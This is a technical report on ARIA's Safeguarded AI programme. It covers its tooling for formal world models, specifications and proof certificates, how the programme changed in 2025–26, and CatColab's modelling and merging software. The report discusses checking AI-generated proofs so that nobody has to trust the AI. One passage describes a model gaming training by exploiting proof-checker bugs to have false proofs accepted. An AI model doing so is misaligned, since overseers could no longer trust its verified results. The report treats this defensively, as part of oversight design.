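# Software backend and human interfaces for collaborative world modelling in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

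## The programme and the work its tools must support

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that the UK Parliament created to fund ambitious research. It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme pays mathematicians, programmers, designers and social scientists to build open-source tools for proving that a system will stay within limits people have chosen. A computer can check these proofs, even if an AI wrote them and designed the system.

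David Dalrymple, the software engineer who conceived the programme and first directed it, set out the original plan in early 2024. It centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that keeps the behaviour of other AI agents safe. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an ARIA call for proposals, describes the gatekeeper as a combination of a formal description of some domain, a formal statement of what counts as safe there, and machine-learning components that propose actions and generate guarantees about them. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), the mathematician John Baez compared the gatekeeper to a mathematical box that can hold a powerful genie.

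### World model, specification and certificate

One example from energy, a domain ARIA had in mind from the start, is a controller that keeps the frequency of a power grid within limits. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The grid should run at 50 hertz and must stay between 49.5 and 50.5. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and the controller corrects it by adjusting batteries and power stations.

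A **world model** is a formal description of how a system and its surroundings can behave, precise enough for a computer to analyse. Write *x* for the grid's deviation from 50 hertz. A very small world model has a single rule: each second, the new deviation is *x* + *u* + *w*, where *u* is the controller's correction and *w* is a disturbance from changing supply and demand, never larger than 0.1 hertz in either direction. (A usable model would need generators, lines, weather and much else.)

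A **specification** is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For the grid, it could require that *x* always stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Many specifications limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding it. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, also calls for specifications that compare a controller with doing nothing, for example by capping the probability of a harmful outcome relative to that baseline.

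Suppose an AI proposes a controller that cancels half of the deviation each second, so that *u* = −0.5*x*. The AI also submits a **certificate**, which is evidence that the system meets its specification within the given world model and that a machine can check with little computation. The certificate here is the claim that a deviation inside the band never leaves it. Under this controller the next deviation is 0.5*x* + *w*, which is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 hertz. Provided the grid starts inside the band, this calculation covers every possible sequence of disturbances, however long, while simulation could only sample some of them.

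A **proof checker** is a program that accepts a proof or certificate only if every step follows the stated rules. If the AI had proposed *u* = −2*x*, which overcorrects, the same claim would fail, because a deviation of 0.5 combined with a disturbance of −0.1 would become −0.6. The checker would reject the certificate, and ARIA wanted the software to return such a counterexample so that the AI or the engineer can see what to repair.

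Most of the programme's logic depends on a good controller and its certificate being easier to check than to find. Finding them can take an enormous amount of search, which a powerful but unreliable AI may do. A small program that people can inspect is enough to check the result, so nobody has to trust the AI.

People still have to trust the checker, its axioms, the world model and the specification. These make up the **trusted base**, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that no proof covers. For example, the world model here leaves out the failure of a large power station. If one fails and the disturbance reaches 0.4 hertz, the deviation can reach 0.65 hertz, well outside the band, even though every step of the proof is correct.

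Adding probabilities makes the model more realistic but does not remove this dependence. An engineer might amend the rule so that disturbances above 0.1 hertz have at most a one in a billion chance of occurring in any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chance that the grid leaves its band during a day is at most 86,400 in a billion, a little under one in 10,000. If the specification allows one in 10,000 per day, the controller passes. But a checker cannot confirm either figure, because one in a billion is a judgement about the weather, the equipment and the market, and one in 10,000 is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

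Continuing to test a world model while the system runs partly protects against errors in the model. A monitor compares incoming measurements with what the model permits, and a simpler backup controller takes over when they disagree. Ammann includes this arrangement among the programme's target applications, with the proof covering the main controller, monitor and backup together. On the grid, the monitor would at least raise an alarm at a disturbance of 0.4 hertz.

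### The strands, the calls and the teams

ARIA first divided the work into three technical areas. TA1, "Scaffolding", was to supply the languages and software, TA2 the machine learning that would use them, and TA3 the applications. TA1 had four parts: theory (TA1.1), backend (TA1.2), human-computer interfaces (TA1.3) and sociotechnical integration (TA1.4). In May 2026 ARIA renamed TA1 "Tooling", the backend "Infrastructure" and the interfaces "Interaction Paradigms". The machine-learning area no longer existed, so ARIA also gave the number TA2 to applications. "TA2" therefore means machine learning in a document from 2025 and applications in one from late 2026. For clarity, this report refers to the backend, interface, sociotechnical, machine-learning and applications strands by name.

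The theory strand designs the languages in which people and AI will write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's page of theory projects, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22, of which seven have closed. Many draw on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. In the grid example, one version of the model gave the disturbance a maximum size but no probabilities, while the other gave it a probability. The languages are hard to design because one framework has to handle both kinds of uncertainty, along with continuous physics, discrete switching and neural networks. Some earlier software lets people build formal models together, notably CatColab, a web environment from the Topos Institute.

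ARIA opened the call for the backend and interface strands on 11 February 2025, offering £14.2 million in total to between three and six teams. Backend projects were to last 27 months and interface projects 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether each should continue. Given the planned start in early June 2025, backend projects would end around September 2027 and interface projects around December 2027, just before the programme closes.

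The backend's job was to turn the theory into professional-grade software. In the call ARIA asked for:

- version control for world models and specifications, so that several people can edit the grid model and recover its history;
- type-checking, which rejects a malformed model (one that adds a frequency to a price, say) before anyone tries to prove anything about it;
- proof-checking for several existing certificate formats as well as any new ones from the theory strand;
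- encryption and fine-grained permissions, since the operator of a real grid will not want its model to leak;
- a working environment for people and AI assistants, on the pattern of AI code editors such as Cursor.

At a later stage, the backend was also meant to let AI agents verify probabilistic claims about particular versions of a neural-network controller. It might also have to package the network as a program that computes exactly the function the proof was about. This matters because a proof about one version of a controller is of little use if the operator installs another.

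ARIA described the interface strand in terms of what its users need. Stakeholders need help stating safety requirements formally and explainably. Domain experts, who know the grid but may not know formal methods, need to write models with AI assistance, audit them, and revise them when a counterexample is found. Reviewers need to check whether proven guarantees and sample runs of the system make sense. ARIA expected frequent prototypes and wanted applicants with a record of delivering bespoke software.

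All of this software must carry both the MIT and the Apache 2 licence, which let almost anyone reuse it, and any patents come with a pledge not to use them aggressively. ARIA chose these terms because it hoped the tools would become a platform on which many parties could verify claims that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms, and parties would have little reason to accept the results of checking software they could not inspect.

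The sociotechnical strand had a separate and earlier call. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), dated 15 October 2024, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, and reserved a further £1 million for a later phase on societal impact. The strand covers questions that the checker cannot settle. Who should take part in choosing the one-in-10,000 limit, and how should they deliberate? What happens when a hospital, a factory and a household disagree about it irreconcilably? Which institutions should oversee the organisations that build and deploy such systems? ARIA wanted some of the answers as algorithms that the backend and interfaces could call, and others as decision procedures that an organisation could write into its bylaws. The planned start was March 2025, so a project that began on time and ran for the full term reached the 18-month limit in September 2026, about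 a year before the backend is due.

ARIA did not expect any one applicant to cover the whole backend, and the teams' own accounts show that the work is divided among them. HASH is a software company that turns an organisation's data into a map of its processes. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons (2026), writes in *Safeguarded AI* that HASH leads the interface strand and also applies the programme's methods to chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA's (2026) interview with the company confirms both roles. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* presents the shared platform that the research lab is building for the other teams' tools. Obsidian Systems lists a multi-year engagement on the programme among the selected client work in *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier*.

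| Team | Area of work | Task | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASH | Interfaces (strand lead); applications | Design how people and AI agents write, elicit and audit world models, specifications and certificates | Vilkinsons |
| Ink & Switch | Shared platform, version control and access control | Build GAIOS, where teams can combine their modelling and simulation tools | Ink & Switch |
| Obsidian Systems | Formal methods and the software around them | Engineer formal methods into software that people can use | Obsidian Systems |
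| Research groups in economics, law, social and political science | Sociotechnical | Work out how affected people choose acceptable risks and how institutions govern the results | ARIA |

Some of the work crosses team boundaries. In *An introduction to the geolog project*, Owen Lynch (2026) describes geolog as a joint effort by several researchers in the programme. Ink & Switch lists geolog among the open-source components it can deliver, according to *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund.

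### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. ARIA had planned to give a single non-profit £18 million to develop the AI that writes models and finds proofs. Dalrymple explained the decision in an ARIA interview of 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought that general-purpose AI would soon acquire most of the needed skills without a dedicated team. He had also come to think that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner.

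The £18 million went to tooling. This exceeds the entire original budget for the backend and interfaces, but tooling also includes the theory and sociotechnical strands.

The cancellation left the backend without some of its intended users, the machine-learning teams that ARIA had expected to say how the software should connect to their training process. The tools must now suit models trained by other companies, which have no obligation to the programme. Dalrymple hopes that these companies will still want the tools as a source of hard training tasks. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can cheat by satisfying only the tests, whereas a proof has to hold for every case. This use requires a much more reliable proof checker, because training that rewards accepted proofs will also reward a false proof that a bug lets through. A model can therefore learn to exploit an error that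 a human mathematician might never encounter.

Dalrymple also wanted the tools to describe more than the control of physical systems, adding software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and more informal knowledge. His leading example was a firewall with a formal proof of correctness, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The backend has to store and check world models of messages and attackers for a firewall, as well as models of frequencies and generators for a grid controller.

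The sociotechnical strand also lost a possible user of its work. Its teams might have tested the governance of the organisation that was to receive the £18 million, or written procedures for its bylaws, but that organisation will not exist. Other organisations would now have to adopt such procedures, presumably some of the companies and public bodies that end up using the tools.

In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, posted on Azimuth on 20 November 2025, Baez described the programme's narrower aim as building a way to specify jobs for an AI and verify that it did them correctly, not the AI itself. He also reported that David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was originally supposed to integrate the many theory teams' formalisms, which Baez considered a huge job.

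By May 2026, Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become its technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the main programme page, announces the succession and states that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives remain unchanged. It adds the aim of developing the tools into open, usable infrastructure.

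ARIA also turned the applications strand towards cybersecurity, where it has since funded eight projects, and dropped a planned second call for physical systems. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. The first demanding users of the tools will therefore mostly be people who verify software and hardware and already have large amounts of code. Grid control remains on Ammann's list of intended uses, but the tools no longer have to meet grid engineers' needs first.

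The thesis of May 2026 brought the largest change for the tools themselves. In the 2025 call the model was a code editor, with a person at the keyboard and an AI assisting. Ammann now makes AI agents the primary users of the backend, working in parallel on proofs perhaps several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. She wants a backend with five properties:

- It stores models and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so that an agent can ask for every part of the grid model that depends on a given generator.
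- It lets agents branch, backtrack and merge, keeps the dead ends on record, and explains a failed merge by the constraint that the two versions violate together.
- It can make a change to the database conditional on a proof, so that every stored theorem is true provided the checker and its axioms are sound.
- It checks many proofs at once, and close to where the AI generates them, because an agent that waits for a slow checker wastes most of its speed.
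- It gives each agent its own copy of the data to work on, and the copies synchronise later.

These are aims, and Ammann calls the plan to combine them a bet. Vilkinsons writes that the aims closely match software HASH has been building for years. That is an encouraging sign that they are feasible, though HASH has a product to promote.

People move from writing proofs to supervising the agents that write them. Ammann reasons from the trusted base that, as AI takes over the search for proofs and machines take over the checking, the remaining errors will mostly be in the specification and the assumptions. In the grid example, one person might review the work behind a thousand certificates by scrutinising the 0.1-hertz bound, the one-in-a-billion figure and the one-in-10,000 limit. The interface has to find those few decisions among everything the agents have produced and show where each came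 from. It should also produce the edge cases that would make an engineer doubt them. The goal is for a small human team to steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents, which is a harder design problem than helping one expert draw one model.

Ammann also gives the sociotechnical strand the new problem of making a proof credible to people who did not produce it. A regulator needs good reason to believe that the grid certificate concerns the controller now running, but the operator may refuse to reveal the network's layout. The tools therefore have to bind a certificate to a particular system and, in some cases, let an outsider check it without seeing the model.

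## Building a world model from smaller models

The world model of the grid in the previous section was a single rule. A usable one would join models of generators, lines, demand and weather. The specialists in these areas write in different languages. A power engineer uses differential equations, which give how fast each quantity changes. Someone planning repairs might draw a **Petri net**, a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that consume and produce them. A fuel planner might prefer a stock-flow diagram, which shows quantities that accumulate and the flows that fill and drain them. The operator's records follow a database schema, which lists tables and the columns in each.

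### One substrate for many modelling languages

Ammann argues that building the programme's tools around any one of these languages would limit in advance which systems anyone could verify. She wants a "meta-ontology", a common substrate in which people can define specialised modelling languages and combine the models they write in them. The idea dates from the start of the programme. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), which summarises a two-day meeting in Birmingham that March, describes every other technical strand as depending on such a language. According to the report, ARIA did not adopt an existing language because Modelica and similar languages for digital twins (software replicas of physical systems) could not express or version-control probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural networks that control those systems.

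Both documents compare the goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the mathematics behind SQL databases. Codd's model gave all tables the same few operations, whatever the tables contained, and an industry of tools came to rely on those operations. A common substrate for models could likewise let one version-control system and one checker work for models of epidemics, firewalls and grids. But a general representation can hide the structure that makes a special case fast. Ammann acknowledges that although a neural network is mathematically just another continuous function, the software needs access to the arrays of numbers inside it to store and analyse it efficiently.

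CatColab implements a version of this idea in software. Topos Institute's *CatColab* describes it as an extensible environment for many specialised languages, or "logics", rather than a general-purpose modelling language. The user picks a logic and builds a model by adding declarations to a notebook, with explanatory text between them. Simulations, pictures and exports go into separate analyses, so the model does not depend on what is later computed from it.

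### How a theory defines a language

CatColab defines its logics with category theory. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for combining arrows that meet end to end. In a causal loop diagram, the objects are quantities, such as the numbers of foxes and rabbits and the amount of grass, and the arrows record only whether one quantity pushes another up or down. More foxes mean fewer rabbits, and more rabbits mean less grass, so both arrows are negative. Combining them gives a positive arrow from foxes to grass, because more foxes mean more grass.

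This category is one model. A description one level up defines the language by stating which kinds of object and arrow any model may contain and how those kinds combine. Causal loop diagrams have one kind of object, the variable, and two kinds of arrow, positive and negative. Two negative arrows in sequence combine into a positive one. Database schemas have two kinds of object, tables and column types, and a column is an arrow from a table to a column type. The type-checker rejects a column drawn in the other direction.

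Such a description is called a **double theory**, after the double category, a structure with two sorts of arrow. One sort represents the kinds of relationship in the language, such as positive and negative influence, and the other represents operations on objects. A transition in a Petri net can have several inputs, so Petri nets need an operation that treats a list of places as a single object from which an arrow can start.

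*Cartesian Double Theories* (Lambert and Patterson, 2023) defines a cartesian double theory *T* as a small double category with finite products, and a model of *T* as a lax functor *M* : *T* → Span(Set) that preserves those products. *M* assigns a set of actual objects to each kind of object, and a span to each kind of relationship. A span is a set of links, each with a source and a target. Because *M* is lax, the model must contain the combination of any two links that meet end to end, but it can also contain links that don't arise in this way. For example, the two negative influences above combine into a positive influence of foxes on grass, which the model must contain. The modeller may also add a positive influence that no such chain explains.

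A double theory governs only the shape of a model, not its meaning. As Topos Institute's *DOTS from double theories* (2025) points out, a user can draw a causal loop diagram first and decide afterwards which equations it stands for. CatColab offers a linear reading, in which foxes remove rabbits at a rate that depends only on the number of foxes. It also offers a Lotka–Volterra reading, based on the standard predator–prey equations, in which the rate depends on the number of foxes times the number of rabbits. The number of rabbits can fall below zero under the linear reading but not under the Lotka–Volterra reading. A certificate about the foxes would therefore have to specify the reading as well as the diagram.

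### An epidemic as a Petri net

Epidemiologists often start from the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people. As a Petri net, it has a place for each group, a token for each person, and two transitions, infection and recovery. Infection consumes one susceptible and one infected token and produces two infected ones. Recovery consumes an infected token and produces a recovered one. A transition can fire only if its input places hold the tokens it consumes.

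Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026), the notes for the March release, extends this net with vaccination. The user opens a new notebook, imports the SIR model under the name `unvax`, and adds a place V for vaccinated people and a transition from `unvax.S` to V. The original SIR model does not change, so other notebooks can keep using it.

The net does not yet include rates. CatColab can add them using **mass action**, a rule from chemistry under which a transition fires at a rate equal to a constant times the product of the amounts in its input places. Tokens leave each input place and enter each output place at that rate. Suppose a town has 990 susceptible and 10 infected people, and nobody has recovered or been vaccinated yet. The constants below are illustrative, with time measured in days.

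| Transition | Inputs → outputs | Rate | People per day at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | S, I → I, I | 0.0005 × S × I | 0.0005 × 990 × 10 = 4.95 |
| Recovery | I → R | 0.1 × I | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Vaccination | S → V | 0.02 × S | 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 |

Adding up the gains and losses of each place gives four differential equations:

- dS/dt = −0.0005 × S × I − 0.02 × S = −4.95 − 19.8 = **−24.75**
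- dI/dt = 0.0005 × S × I − 0.1 × I = 4.95 − 1 = **3.95**
- dR/dt = 0.1 × I = **1**
- dV/dt = 0.02 × S = **19.8**

Infection removes one infected token and returns two, so the second equation has a net gain of one. The four results sum to zero because people only move between groups. The number of infected people grows while 0.0005 × S exceeds 0.1, that is, until only 200 people remain susceptible.

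Since version 0.5, CatColab has displayed the equations it generates from a net. People often get this step wrong. In *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1*, Hosgood (2026) rebuilt a published model of the immune response to respiratory viruses by hand, and reports making repeated errors in turning the diagram back into equations. One of these errors remains in the post, which states the mass-action rule correctly but prints the infection terms with their signs reversed, so that infection appears to reduce the number of infected cells.

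The same net supports two other analyses, which Topos describes in *CatColab v0.4* (2026). A stochastic simulation treats people as individuals and fires transitions at random, which matters when numbers are small. If the town starts with one infected person instead of ten, the equations still predict an epidemic, but the outbreak has about a one in five chance of dying out early. The other analysis, a reachability check, determines which arrangements of tokens the net can reach from a given start. Like the grid certificate, it covers every possible order of events. For example, a town with no infected people can never acquire any, because the infection transition requires an infected token to fire.

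### What type-checking cannot catch

The type-checker accepts the vaccination model because every transition runs from places to places, but it has no information about the disease. Immunity to many infections fades, so the example model in Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) returns recovered people to the susceptible group. If a modeller forgets this transition, the net is still well-formed and the type-checker will accept it.

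Early data would not reveal the omission either. Suppose recovered and vaccinated people both lose immunity at a rate of 0.01 a day, or after 100 days on average. Two extra transitions, from R to S and from V to S, would describe this. R and V are empty on the first day, so the new transitions cannot fire and the four results above stay the same.

The two models' predictions diverge later. Without waning immunity, vaccination keeps shrinking the susceptible group until the disease disappears, whereas with waning the number of infected people settles at about 36. At that steady level, S must be 200. Infection and vaccination then remove 0.1 × I + 4 people a day from the susceptible group, while waning returns 0.01 × (800 − I), and these balance when I is about 36. An AI using the model without waning could write a correct proof that infections eventually fall below five for good, and a checker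 could accept it, even though the disease would persist in the town.

Diagrams can show reviewers more of a modeller's assumptions than equations do. In the model that Hosgood rebuilt, infected cells release virus, release interferon (a protein that helps other cells resist infection), and die. Each process adds one term to the equations, proportional to the number of infected cells. A single transition in the diagram could account for all three terms, or each could have its own, and the equations would be identical. If there is one underlying process, a drug that blocks it stops all three effects, whereas if there are three, a drug might stop only the release of virus. Hosgood, who is not a biologist, had to choose between these versions and used three transitions. An immunologist can see that choice in the diagram and object to it, which is hard to do from equations that are the same for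 both versions.

The rebuilding exercise also exposed gaps in the software. In the virus model, an infection uses up virus particles and cells at different rates, but CatColab then allowed only one rate for each transition. Version 0.5 added separate rates for each input and output. The activation of B-cells, which slows down as more of them become active, is harder to represent. The equation has a single self-limiting term, *m*V(1 − B). Mass action can represent it only in the expanded form *m*V − *m*VB, which the diagram shows as two separate processes that happen to cancel. Hosgood marked this term with a warning sign in the finished diagram.

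### Joining models by shared variables

Vaccination added one place and one transition to an existing model. CatColab can also join several existing models through variable sharing, in which the user declares that a variable in one model and a variable in another are the same.

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), the notes for the June release, describes a model of grass, rabbits and foxes built from a small reusable causal loop diagram. The diagram has two variables, Prey and Predator. Prey have a positive influence on predators, and predators have a negative influence on prey. The user imports this diagram twice. In the copy named RG, Prey is Grass and Predator is Rabbit. In the copy named FR, Prey is Rabbit and Predator is Fox. RG.Predator and FR.Prey both refer to the rabbits, so the combined model has three variables and four arrows. Version 0.6 can also draw this pattern of connections,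 which gives readers an overview of a large model.

Under the Lotka–Volterra reading, the equation for rabbits collects a term from each copy:

dRabbit/dt = *r* × Rabbit + *a* × Grass × Rabbit − *b* × Fox × Rabbit

Here *r* is the rabbits' own rate of growth or decline, *a* measures how much they gain from grass, and *b* measures how many they lose to foxes. Neither copy alone contains this equation.

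To do this, the software has to record that RG.Predator and FR.Prey are equal. A common method is **union-find**, a data structure that keeps names in groups and merges two groups whenever the user declares a member of one equal to a member of the other. AlgebraicJulia, an older family of category-theoretic modelling packages, uses it widely. Union-find is simple, has ready-made implementations in most programming languages, and extends to e-graphs, which track equal expressions as well as equal names.

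The drawback, according to *0002 DoubleTT* (Patterson, 2026), a design document for CatColab, is that all members of a group have the same standing, so nothing determines which name to display. The rabbits could appear as RG.Predator, as FR.Prey or under both names. In a model with many layers, one variable could have a dozen names.

CatColab instead uses DoubleTT, a type theory that Owen Lynch implemented. A type theory is a formal language in which every expression has a type and fixed rules determine which expressions are valid. DoubleTT composes models with two standard devices:

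- A **record type** lists named fields and the type of each. The predator–prey diagram is a record with two variables and two arrows.
- A **singleton type** has exactly one value, so giving a field a singleton type fixes the field to that value.

The user creates Grass, Rabbit and Fox in a new top-level record and then fixes the fields of each copy to them. In a simplified version of DoubleTT's notation:

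```
FoodChain := [
  Grass  : Variable,
  Rabbit : Variable,
  Fox    : Variable,
  RG : PredatorPrey & [ .Prey := Grass,  .Predator := Rabbit ],
  FR : PredatorPrey & [ .Prey := Rabbit, .Predator := Fox ]
]
```

DoubleTT compares two names by evaluating each one until it can't be simplified further. RG.Predator and FR.Prey both evaluate to Rabbit, so they are equal, and Rabbit is the name to display. The software doesn't need to build the groups that union-find relies on.

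The same evaluation works at any depth. If an ecologist imports FoodChain into a model of a valley and fixes its Rabbit to one of that model's variables, all the inner names evaluate to that variable. In AlgebraicJulia, programmers had to write Julia code to carry out a sequence of compositions. Patterson notes that the programming language Standard ML went through a similar change. Its 1990 version let programmers declare two types equal without defining either in terms of the other, and the 1997 version largely replaced this with one-way definitions like those in DoubleTT.

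Canonical names matter to the programme. When an agent asks for every part of the grid model that depends on a given generator, the answer is easier to produce and audit if the generator has one name throughout.

Sharing a variable between models also assumes that it represents the same quantity in each, which CatColab cannot check. For example, two Petri nets might each have a place for the susceptible population, but one counts people and the other counts households. The type-checker accepts the merger because both are places, and the combined model then gives the wrong infection rates.

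### What CatColab can express and simulate

With the June release, users could compose models by variable sharing in all of CatColab's logics, though the computations they could then run depended on the logic.

| Kind of model | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Causal loop diagrams | Simulation with linear or Lotka–Volterra equations; search for feedback loops |
| Petri nets | Mass-action equations, stochastic simulation and reachability checks |
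| Stock-flow diagrams | Mass-action equations, but no arbitrary formulas for flows |
| Polynomial differential equations | Display of equations and simulation |
| Database schemas | Generation of SQL code |
| Partial differential equations | Simulation through outside software, without type-checking of the equations |
| Agent-based models | Planned |
| Hybrid systems and neural networks | No dedicated logic in releases 0.4 to 0.6 |

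Differential equations were added late because they fit the original design badly. In a category, arrows that meet must combine into a third arrow, but terms in an equation do not combine this way. In *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) proposed dropping that requirement for quantitative models while keeping the rest of the machinery. The resulting theory has one kind of object, the state variable, and one kind of relationship, the contribution, which runs from a list of variables to a single variable. A contribution from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to *y* adds the term *k* × *x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ to the rate of change of *y*.

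These polynomial terms can also describe periodic behaviour. The notes for version 0.6 define sine and cosine as two variables that drive each other, then import them into a larger model. A grid model could include a daily demand cycle in the same way.

Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary over space as well as time, such as heat or flowing water. Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, connected CatColab to Decapodes, a Julia package for simulating systems described by these equations. The target example was the Klausmeier model of plants and water, whose two parts share the variables for plant biomass and surface water. A 2024 attempt had been held back because CatColab could not then represent operations with several inputs at this level or combine the equations of two parts. By July 2026 the connection worked,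 but the mathematicians did not yet have a precise account of what makes such a set of equations well formed, so CatColab stores the equations without type-checking them. According to White (2026), in *Our Summer Research Associates in 2026*, Cuffaro's summer project was to close this gap.

The largest shortfall is in handling uncertainty. Stochastic simulation of Petri nets produces random histories, but checking a specification such as "at most one in 10,000 per day" requires a bound that covers all of them. Ammann also wants models to include Knightian uncertainty, such as the grid disturbance before it was assigned a probability.

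CatColab can express the grid controller's correction, since −0.5*x* is a polynomial term. But each term in that logic has a fixed coefficient, so a modeller cannot state that a disturbance may take any value up to 0.1 hertz, or assign a probability to a larger one. Topos Institute's *A uniform type theory for internal languages of categorical structures* (2026), the abstract of a talk given in May, may offer a way to express both. It proposes a single method for deriving convenient notations for many structures, including Markov categories, in which arrows represent random processes. The proposal was still preliminary at the time of the talk.

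A common substrate should also let people combine models from different logics, for example a Petri net of an epidemic with a causal loop diagram of public behaviour. CatColab's developers list this as a future feature. They have in mind a method called model migration, which translates a model from one theory into another. Patterson sketched how it could turn a plain graph of species into Lotka–Volterra equations. The software would first move the graph into a larger theory that contains both languages, along with rules that create a variable for each species and an interaction term for each link. It would then extract only the equations. In February 2026 Patterson wrote that nobody had yet studied such migrations theoretically. By 23 November Topos Institute had published a post by Elin Griffiths on using this method to turn food chains into differential equations.

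### What became of the single language

Beyond software that hosts many languages, ARIA originally wanted its theory strand to produce a single document, a "dissertation-length" definition covering world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. Its page of theory projects still states this aim. The teams began from very different mathematics, and some planned the integration themselves. In *Category Theorists in AI*, a list of projects from February 2025, one team intends either to embed other formalisms in its own theory of probability or to embed its theory in them.

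That plan was dropped before the end of the year. In November 2025 Baez reported on Azimuth that all but a few teams had been cut from the main project and could now work on whatever they liked. The remaining work had three parts: a "categorical core", software for programming with the concepts of category theory; a general framework called DOTS; and example applications, including coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data. David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to explain all of this in a 300-page thesis by September 2026. Baez was outside the project and apologised in advance for any errors. Most of the theory projects on ARIA's page are still active, which is consistent with his account if they are continuing under their grants without contributing to a common language.

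The double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) is a general account of how parts make up a whole. To apply it, a mathematician specifies a collection of systems, the interfaces through which they connect, and the possible interactions between interfaces. A composition rule then uses an interaction to combine several systems with matching interfaces into one larger system.

Every double theory gives an instance of DOTS, in which composition means gluing models along shared parts, as with the rabbits. DOTS also allows more flexible connections, such as a grid sensor's output feeding a controller, where the two devices do not simply share a variable. It also covers systems that do not resemble categories, which double theories handle poorly. Unlike the original plan, such a framework can leave the modelling languages separate and standardise how their models compose.

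In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann still promises a reference definition with formal semantics, composition operators and a library of results about what can be composed. The work published in 2026 looks more like several languages developed in parallel. One post in a programme notebook hosted by Ink & Switch presents stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets as "a common language for complex systems". These extend Petri nets with random events, changing quantities and tokens that carry data, which brings them closer than CatColab to the hybrid and probabilistic models that the programme wants. The post applies them to an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. Another post introduces alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. According to *ACT for modeling*, a forum discussion among category theorists, some ideas from DOTS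 are being incorporated into CatColab.

DOTS was still hard for outsiders to use in mid-2026. White reports that Khyathi Komalan, a mathematics undergraduate, joined Topos that summer to help write introductory material and a worked example of a safeguarded AI workflow. Topos did not announce the 300-page thesis in any of the posts it listed between mid-October and late November, though it may have appeared elsewhere. The listed posts include advertisements for a type theorist and a postdoctoral researcher on compositional specifications.

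## Storing and merging models edited by many people and agents

The programme also needs somewhere to keep these models while many people and AI agents change them at once. Programmers already have two kinds of tool for this. Git, the standard version-control system, keeps the history of a folder of files and lets people work on separate branches. An ordinary database keeps structured records and enforces rules about them. The five properties Ammann wants from the backend combine features of both.

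| Aim | Git | Ordinary database | Backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured objects | Compares text line by line | Stores typed records in tables | Stores models, specifications and proofs as linked objects |
| Branching and merging | Branches and merges text | Usually has one current version | Branches and merges objects, and names the constraint behind a failed merge |
| Provenance (where each change came from) | Records commits, though people often delete failed branches | Usually overwrites old values | Keeps dead ends as well as successes |
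| Proof-aware writes | Accepts any text | Rejects writes that break simple rules | Can demand a proof before accepting a write |
| Local copies | Full copy on each machine, which people synchronise by command | Usually one central server | Full copy for each agent, with synchronisation in the background |

Git combines two versions by **three-way merge**, which compares both with their last common ancestor and keeps the changes from each. If both sides changed the same line, Git stops and a person has to resolve the conflict. This works for prose and most program code but can ruin a structured file. Ink & Switch's *The Buzz Around Backstitch* describes how a conflict during a Git merge can leave a project that nobody can open in the game engine Godot, which saves its projects as text. A Petri net saved as text would be just as fragile. If one person deletes a place near the top of the file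 and another adds a transition to that place near the bottom, Git merges the two edits without reporting a conflict, and the transition now points to a place that no longer exists.

Dolt, a commercial product, already combines a database with version control. DoltHub's *Three-way Merge in a SQL Database* (2024) describes it as a SQL database with a Git-style history that merges tables instead of lines of text. Dolt's rules can, for example, limit a column to certain values or forbid duplicates. Ammann wants to go much further by making checking a database rule the same operation as checking a proof, so that a rule could be any property that someone can prove. The checking should also be incremental, so that adding a fact does not force the software to re-check everything else.

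### How a CRDT merges edits

The usual way to keep local copies in sync is a **conflict-free replicated data type** (CRDT), a data structure whose separately edited copies always merge to the same result. CatColab and GAIOS both use Automerge, an open-source CRDT library that Ink & Switch maintains. If Ana and Ben both lose their connection while editing the epidemic model on their laptops, they can keep working and merge their copies into the same model when they reconnect.

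1. Ana adds a vaccination transition just after the recovery transition, and Ben adds waning immunity in the same spot. Automerge saves each edit on the laptop at once, without contacting a server.
2. Automerge gives each edit a unique identifier, made from a counter and a code for the device, and notes which earlier edits it builds on.
3. It records the position as "after recovery" and not as "at line 6", so the instruction still makes sense when other people have inserted lines above.
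4. When the laptops reconnect, they exchange the edits that the other lacks. The order of arrival does not matter.
5. Both copies keep both transitions and use the identifiers to put them in order. Since every copy applies the same rule, the notebooks end up identical.

If Ana and Ben had both renamed the same place, Automerge would use the identifiers to pick the same name to show on every copy, and keep the other in the document's data. Users can keep working without settling conflicts first.

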